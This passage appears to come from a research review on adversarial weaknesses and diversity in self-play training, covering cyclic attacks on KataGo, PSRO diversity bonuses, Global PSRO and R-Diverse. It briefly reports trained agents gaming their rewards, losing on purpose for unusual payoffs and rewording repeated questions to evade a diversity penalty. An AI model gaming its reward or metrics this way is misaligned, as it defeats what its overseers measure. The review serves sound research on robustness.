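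This is the clearest experiment on whether the type of network causes the weakness. It shows that a program without a convolutional network can have the weakness too, which makes self-play a more likely cause. The type of network could still make a difference. The transformer was trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 15,000 for the 2022 KataGo network, and it was weaker with the same amount of search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might still solve the problem.

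*ResTNet* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. The mixed network significantly reduced the original cyclic adversary's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. But that adversary had trained against KataGo, so this is a weaker test than training a new one against the mixed network. The experiments with added positions showed that a program can resist an old adversary almost completely and still lose to a retrained one.

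### More search

Search could make up for a network's error by looking far enough ahead to find the capture. More search reduced the adversary's win rate in each of the following cases.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original cyclic | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, with added positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
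| December 2023, with more positions | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

*Adversarial policies in Go* gives the 27% figure. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, and the 17.5% figure from only 40. The 2022 program still lost most games at 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search seems to work better when the network has already had some training against the attack, perhaps because the network's estimates improve sooner as the capture approaches. The rows also differ in their adversaries, so they aren't direct evidence of this.

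These tests varied how much KataGo searched. It always used the same general search method, so the tests don't show whether a program that searched differently would share the weakness.

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Developers have continued to train KataGo since then, and its software now also supports transformers. In 2026, the professional player Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, but he apparently didn't use an adversarial strategy, so the match is not good evidence about cyclic attacks. Training a new adversary against today's networks would test whether they still have the weakness.

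### More opponents of the same kind

Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way. They suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in PSRO, might find the cyclic attack and remove the weakness. The available tests of population training against new adversaries come from much simpler games.

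*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* compared ordinary self-play with training one main agent against several opponents. The opponents had the same network design, learning method and goal, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. This setup reverses GPT-Red's, in which one attacker faces several defenders. The researchers then froze the main agent and trained adversaries against it for up to twice as many steps as the agent had trained.

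In one version of Laser Tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps. It needed almost twice as many when the agent had trained against 80 opponents. This made the agent harder to beat, but each opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so the defence used 81 times as many training steps in total as self-play.

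The ranking also depended on how long the adversaries trained. With more training, adversaries attacking population-trained agents eventually outperformed them on average, while those attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. By the end, self-play looked like the more robust method. The paper suggests that training an adversary against self-play agents may be less stable, in which case the later results reflect a problem with the attackers.

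The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player, the defender, knows which is the real target. The other player, the aggressor, has to work it out by watching. The researchers could not find a successful adversary in the basic game, so they added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 meaningless signals. Players do best to ignore these signals, but they gave the adversary a way to confuse its opponent. Adversaries succeeded when there were 50 or more possible signals, but not when there were fewer than 25.

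Training against two opponents made the aggressor much more robust in Simple Push, and using up to 16 gave no clear further benefit. The joint-miss calculation with five attackers predicts this pattern when some misses have a shared cause. But the paper gives a simpler explanation, that the game has only a handful of broad strategies and two opponents may be enough to cover them.

Because the opponents in this work differ only in their seeds, it shows that adding opponents can remove some weaknesses without any change to the opponents' networks or learning methods. It can't show whether 80 opponents that varied in those ways would have done better, and it doesn't compare the two defences at the same total compute.

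### A steady self-play score that hides a decline

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) tried a less demanding change, having the training opponent play randomly in some games. In the paper's game, two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid and claim the squares they stand on. They can also lock a square so the opponent can't take it back. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins.

Singh fixed five programming errors and then trained two agents against each other. After 8,000 games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6%, compared with the 50% that a second random player would win. Throughout this decline, it won about half its games against its training partner.

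Singh then replaced the partner's moves with random ones in 20% of the training games. Across ten runs, agents trained this way averaged 77.1% against the random player, with individual results from 55.7% to 93.9%.

Singh attributes the decline to the agents having adapted too closely to each other. That may be right, but a score of 50% would also result if both agents had become worse players. Playing the 12,000-game agent against its 8,000-game version would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that had only become more specialized might still beat its earlier self.

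The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the two win rates suggest. The random player used in testing is the same one that Singh added to training, so the 77.1% doesn't show that agents do better against unfamiliar opponents. The decline also appears to come from a single run, and Singh's statistical test treats 21.6% as a fixed value, ignoring how much it might vary. A random player also doesn't look for weaknesses. The Go program with the transformer was good enough to beat professionals but still lost to an adversary that looked for them.

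Singh's other tests show that a high self-play score can also be misleading. An agent whose network inputs were not put on a common scale won 97–100% of its recent games against its training partner but only 12.6% against the random player.

### Same-engine and different-engine opponents in chess

*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) varied whether a chess agent's opponent came from the same engine. Each agent has a fixed move predictor and a set of small, evolving networks that can change the agent's choice of move. In each generation, 20 agents play 20 games each, and the best half survive and produce variations of themselves.

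Most of these experiments used Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Agreement is the share of moves on which an evolved agent plays the move its predictor ranks first.

| Agent's predictor | Opponent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maia2 at 1400 | Maia2 at 1100 | 50% throughout |
| Maia2 at 1400 | Maia2 at 1400 | 100% by generation 13 |
| Maia2 at 1600 | Maia2 at 1600 | 100% by generation 7 |
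| Maia2 at 1400 | Maia2 at 1600 | 100% by generation 8 |
| Maia2 at 1600 | Stockfish at about 1600 | 30.7% on average over three runs |

Resendez Prado concludes that agents lose their individual style when they play their own engine and keep it when they play a different one, and predicts that self-play in general suppresses variety. The two rows with Maia2 at 1600 as the predictor are the best comparison, because they have the same agent engine and opponents with similar ratings. However, Stockfish chooses moves by calculation and Maia2 by imitating people, so the opponents differ in much more than whether they are related to the agent. The opponents also never learn, so the experiment tests play against fixed opponents rather than self-play.

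The way agents earn their fitness scores is a bigger problem:

fitness = 0.6 × agreement + 0.2 × calibration + 0.2 × win rate

Calibration measures whether the agent follows its predictor when the predictor is confident and departs from it otherwise. An agent that always copied its predictor would score at least 0.6, even if it lost every game. An agent with 30.7% agreement could score at most 0.184 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.584. So the formula pushes agents towards copying, whoever the opponent is. If agreement means what the paper says it means, the agents that played Stockfish had missed an easy way to score higher, not found a valuable style. They may have missed it because they evolved for only 20 generations.

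Resendez Prado's discussion suggests that agreement may instead compare the agent with its opponent. It describes agreement as limited by how often their engines prefer the same move, and it gives a figure of 22.5% for an engine with no evolved networks. If agreement is measured this way, it would be low with any opponent that prefers different moves, and the measure itself would largely explain the contrast between Maia2 and Stockfish.

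On either reading, the experiment records which moves the agents choose but doesn't test which strategies can beat them. KataGo and Leela Zero were trained separately and often replied differently to the same adversary, yet one person beat both with the same strategy.

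## Whether a higher diversity score means fewer weaknesses

Researchers have used at least six kinds of evidence to judge variety or its effects, and all of them can mislead.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Word sequences that recur across texts | One trick in new words |
| Embedding distance | The meanings of texts | One trick applied to new topics |
| Strategy labels | The categories that attacks fall into | Kinds of attack that nobody has listed |
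| Payoff vectors | Each agent's scores against a set of opponents | Differences that only an absent opponent would bring out |
| Transfer | Whether attacks that beat one opponent also beat others | A shared weakness that needs a slightly different attack each time |
| Exploitability | How much the best opponent can win | How many weaknesses there are |

The text-based measures have other problems. Tava found that embedding distance can fall just because attacks get longer, and DACE's grid counts one role-play trick used on 12 subjects as 12 strategies.

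Testing whether an attack transfers to other agents can miss a shared weakness or make different weaknesses look the same. The cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, but a person beat it by adapting the same attack. Two attacks that beat exactly the same defenders may exploit different weaknesses, especially if the defenders are weak enough to lose to almost any attack.

Exploitability comes closest to measuring what matters, but it reflects only the worst case. "Always rock" and "always resign" both have an exploitability of 1, although only paper beats the first and every move beats the second. A defender with ten equally serious weaknesses could fix nine of them without lowering its exploitability.

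### Adding a resigner or a scissors player

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far a diversity score and exploitability can come apart. Suppose a population contains only a rock player, and a designer can add either a player who always resigns or one who always plays scissors. Resigning counts as a loss. The players' scores against rock, paper and scissors, in that order, are

rock: (0, −1, 1)

resigner: (−1, −1, −1)

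scissors: (−1, 1, 0)

One way to measure how much a newcomer adds is the distance between its scores and the rock player's:

resigner: √((−1)² + 0² + (−2)²) = √5, or about 2.24

scissors: √((−1)² + 2² + (−1)²) = √6, or about 2.45

The resigner seems to add almost as much variety as the scissors player. If the resigner lost 2 points instead of 1, its distance would be 3.74, and it would seem to add more than the scissors player.

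To see how much each newcomer helps, find the mixture of members that gives a best-responding opponent the least:

- With rock and the resigner, paper beats both members. The opponent wins 1 point per game whatever the mixture, so the lowest exploitability is still 1.
- With rock and scissors, let *r* be the probability of rock. The opponent averages 2*r* − 1 by playing paper, 1 − *r* by playing rock and −*r* by playing scissors. The highest of these is smallest when 2*r* − 1 = 1 − *r*, which gives *r* = 2/3 and an exploitability of 1/3.
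- With rock, paper and scissors, the even mixture brings exploitability down to 0.

The distances of 2.24 and 2.45 also depend on testing the newcomers against all three moves. The original population has only rock, and both newcomers score −1 against it. If they are tested only against rock, both are at a distance of 1 from the rock player, and their scores in the payoff table are identical.

The improvement to 1/3 is also easy to miss. Rock beats scissors, so the equilibrium mixture of those two members is "always rock", which still has an exploitability of 1. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that the exploitability of a population's equilibrium mixture can even rise as the population grows. They describe a proposal to compare training methods by the least exploitable mixture that each population can produce, whatever mixture the method used in training.

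### The policy hull

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, call this standard population exploitability:

population exploitability = the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the members

The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of a population's policies. For example, the hull of rock and scissors contains every way of choosing at random between the two. The gamescape represents each mixture only by its results against particular opponents, so two different mixtures with the same results count as one point.

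Five of the six diversity measures that Bighashdel and colleagues compare are designed to enlarge the gamescape. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has a "high" version of each move. A high move beats its ordinary version instead of drawing with it, and otherwise gets the same results as the ordinary move.

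The player's population contains ordinary scissors, high rock and high paper. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The player can add one of two candidates:

| Candidate | Scores against the opponent's population | Enlarges the gamescape | Population exploitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scissors | (−1, 1, 0) | No | 0.33 |
| Ordinary rock half the time, high rock the other half | (0.5, −1, −0.25) | Yes | 0.40 |

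Population exploitability, in the last column, is half the gap between two figures, because the two players have different populations. The first is the 1 point per game that the player can win with high paper against anyone in the opponent's population. The second is the most that the player's original population can guarantee if the opponent can use any ordinary move. That is 0.2, achieved by playing scissors and high rock two-fifths of the time each and high paper the rest, so population exploitability is 0.40. Adding high scissors raises the guarantee to 1/3, which lowers population exploitability to 0.33. Adding the half-and-half player leaves it at 0.40.

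High scissors looks like a copy of ordinary scissors because the opponent's population has no scissors player to reveal the difference. The half-and-half player looks new, but it never does better than the high rock already in the population, and it does worse against ordinary rock. Selecting players by a diversity measure based on payoffs would therefore add the weak half-and-half player instead of the useful high scissors. Yao and colleagues also warn that, without careful tuning, rewarding a larger gamescape can lead an agent to lose on purpose to get unusual payoffs.

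Their alternative rewards each new agent for its distance from the policy hull:

payoff against the opponents' mixture + λ × distance from the nearest mixture of existing members

The distance compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, averaged over the situations that arise in play. An agent gets no bonus if it behaves like a mixture already in the population. The weight of the bonus is set by λ.

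Yao and colleagues say that improving this measure guarantees a better approximation to equilibrium, but enlarging a hull guarantees only that population exploitability won't rise. Adding the resigner to the rock player, for example, enlarges the hull but leaves population exploitability at 1. The resigner, scissors and paper players are all equally far from rock by this measure, because the rock player never makes any of those choices. In this example, the method would still add paper first, because its payoff term rewards beating rock.

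Yao and colleagues also prove that if each round finds the best solution, the hull keeps growing until population exploitability reaches 0. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

### What happened when the bonus changed

Yao and colleagues varied the diversity weight in the seven-hill game on which Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method, and in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with a six-card deck. The table shows the exploitability of the final populations.

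| Game | No diversity bonus | Best weight tested | Largest weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hills | 0.409 | 0.017, with λ = 2 | 0.082, with λ = 50 |
| Leduc poker | 0.590 | 0.356, with λ = 0.5 | 0.664, with λ = 5 |

These results are good evidence that a diversity bonus can remove weaknesses, because in both games the improvement at the best weight was much larger than the variation between runs. They also show that more weight on diversity isn't always better. In Leduc poker, the largest weight may have been worse than no bonus, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from only three runs.

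Yao and colleagues also tested their method on the payoff table of 888 StarCraft agents, where it reduced both exploitability and population exploitability more than the other methods did. The comparison with earlier diversity measures is limited in larger games. They left two methods out of the poker experiment, the determinantal method because it could not scale to reinforcement learning and another because its code was not available.

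They also tested a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid secretly for prizes. This version was too large for them to calculate exploitability exactly. Their agents won between 58% and 64% of games against three other versions of PSRO. That shows an advantage over those opponents, but all four methods could still share a weakness.

### Choosing agents by the weaknesses they remove

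A more direct approach is to estimate how much each possible addition would lower population exploitability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, do this with a method called Global PSRO:

1. The method forms several mixtures of the current members. One comes from the usual solver, and the others are random.
2. A single neural network learns a response to each mixture, which produces a set of candidates.
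3. The method considers adding each candidate in turn. It trains an opponent to exploit the enlarged population while adjusting the population's mixture to resist, which gives an estimate of population exploitability.
4. It adds the candidate with the best estimate, allowing for some error in the estimates. It also adds the opponent that it trained against that candidate's population.

Zhang and colleagues give a strong theoretical reason to look beyond the population's own results. They prove that for any solver that uses only the results between existing members, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy.

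All the methods had the same total amount of play, and each was trained four times. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, Global PSRO ended with an estimated population exploitability of 0.046. Yao and colleagues' diversity method ended between 0.149 and 0.309, depending on the solver.

The same experiment also compares PSRO with and without the diversity bonus for each solver. AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics are alternatives to the Nash equilibrium, and the uniform solver gives every member the same weight.

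| Solver | Half the budget, no bonus | Half the budget, with bonus | Full budget, no bonus | Full budget, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Uniform | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The populations with the bonus had higher estimates with all four solvers halfway through, but lower estimates with three of them by the end. Diversity may therefore hurt at first and help later, so a short experiment could lead to the opposite conclusion from a long one.

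Some of these differences are too small to mean much. True population exploitability can't rise when a population only gains members, yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 at the halfway point to 0.084 at the next measurement. The estimates can therefore be off by about 0.03, and the final differences for the Nash and AlphaRank solvers are only 0.018.

Global PSRO's advantage over the diversity method is larger than that. However, the final estimates in Goofspiel come from a larger version of the procedure Global PSRO uses to choose its agents, which could favour it. Global PSRO also did better in Leduc poker, where exact calculation is possible, but ordinary PSRO with the Nash solver did slightly better than Global PSRO in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game.

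Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving Global PSRO's candidates a diversity bonus. This improved results most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. Performance fell sharply when they kept the usual candidates but chose among them at random. Diversity seems most useful for producing candidates when a separate test identifies which of them remove a weakness.

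That check needs an opponent that can find the weakness. Training one such opponent already took a lot of compute in Go, and this method would need to test several candidates in every round.

### Questions that look different but need the same skill

Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *R-Diverse* how a text-based diversity reward can indicate growing variety while a model repeats itself more. They studied R-Zero, in which a challenger writes maths questions and a solver answers them. Both start from the same model and train in turn with GRPO.

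The solver answers each question several times. If *s* is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns

min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − repetition penalty

The first term is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers agree, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. To calculate the penalty, R-Zero groups the questions in the current batch by similar wording. A question in a group of 20 from a batch of 100 has a penalty of 0.2, before any weighting.

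The penalty fell during training, as it would if the questions were becoming more varied. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Li and colleagues call this a "diversity illusion" and identify two causes. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger can repeat questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so the challenger can reword the same question. For instance, three questions opened differently but all asked how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart.

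R-Diverse has a remedy for each cause. The first is a memory of suitable questions from every earlier round. It adds a penalty based on a new question's similarity to its closest match and its average similarity to the whole memory:

0.5 × max(0, closest − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average − 0.25)

A question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and an average similarity of 0.35 would lose 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the largest possible reward for difficulty. The closest-match penalty lowers the reward for near-copies, while the average penalty lowers it for questions in areas the challenger has already covered heavily. The memory also supplies 30% of the solver's training questions, to preserve the solver's earlier skills.

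The second remedy changes how the system measures similarity. A coding model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic symbols in place of names, and another model turns the program into an embedding. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles should then have very similar embeddings, because the same equations solve both.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model for five rounds. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

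| Model and method | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was only slightly ahead of R-Zero after three rounds. Its main advantage is that, unlike R-Zero, it didn't decline afterwards. On the smaller model, removing the memory lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the new similarity measure lowered it to 50.5. Part of the memory's benefit came from letting the solver practise old questions, since removing that practice alone lowered the score to 51.2.

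Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the steady improvement is less certain than it appears from the averages. Between rounds 3 and 4, the smaller model's average rose by about one point because its score on one test, AIME25, jumped from 6.25 to 16.04. Its average on the other six tests fell by about half a point.

GPT-4o judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions to be duplicates, compared with 59% of R-Zero's. Both percentages are high partly because GPT-4o had instructions to count questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone. The comparison isn't fully independent, though, because the earlier questions shown to GPT-4o were selected using R-Diverse's own similarity measure.

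The experiment supports measuring diversity by the skill behind a question instead of its wording, but it doesn't test whether doing so leaves fewer weaknesses for an adversary to exploit. The method would also be hard to apply to attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work where problems are hard to express as code. A maths question has a procedure that solves it, but a program describing an attack would need to capture why the defender fails, and often nobody knows the reason.

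### Testing for useful variety

A test for imposed weakness could compare two populations, one trained with a diversity reward and one without it:

1. Give both populations the same total computing power, including any used to calculate diversity.
2. Compare them at a point when they do equally well against a fixed set of ordinary opponents. Otherwise, one may be harder to exploit just because it plays better in general.
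3. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
4. Freeze each population and train a fresh adversary against it, with the same budget each time.
5. Repeat step 4 with adversaries from other lineages, which may find weaknesses that the first adversary shares.
6. Remove each agent that the diversity reward added, one at a time, and train an adversary against what remains.

Step 2 should match whole populations, not individual members, because AlphaStar's exploiters could be useful without being strong players overall.

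If the diverse population consistently loses less to the adversaries, its variety is probably useful. Step 6 then shows which members make it useful. In a population of rock, paper, scissors and an agent that always resigns, removing the resigning agent leaves the lowest exploitability at 0, while removing any of the others raises it to 1/3.

Removal can also make a useful agent look unnecessary. If the population has two scissors players, removing either one doesn't change exploitability, but removing both raises it to 1/3. Removing agents in pairs would reveal this. An agent may also have helped during training by exposing a flaw that a main agent then fixed. To detect that, researchers would have to repeat the training without the agent, which takes much more compute than removing it from a finished population.

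The studies by Yao, Zhang and Li and their colleagues each meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Yao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing power | Same amount of training per new agent in poker | Same total amount of play | Same number of rounds |
| Equal strength | No | No | No |
| Several seeds | Five runs in most tests | Four runs | None reported |
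| Fresh adversary | Exact calculation in small games | Exact calculation in small games, a trained opponent in larger ones | No |
| Other lineages | Not needed in small games | Not needed in small games | Questions from outside tests, but no adversary |
| Removal of each added agent | No | No | No |

In the small games, exact calculation covers every possible opponent, so adversaries from other lineages aren't needed. Zhang and Li and their colleagues removed parts of their methods, which tests the training procedure but not how much each agent contributes.

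Other experiments fill some of the gaps. Yu and colleagues tested DACE's defenders against five outside attack methods, which is the closest any of this work on language models comes to steps 4 and 5. Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues with and without whole groups of exploiters. In the Go and Laser Tag studies, researchers trained fresh adversaries against frozen agents but did not compare training with and without a diversity reward.
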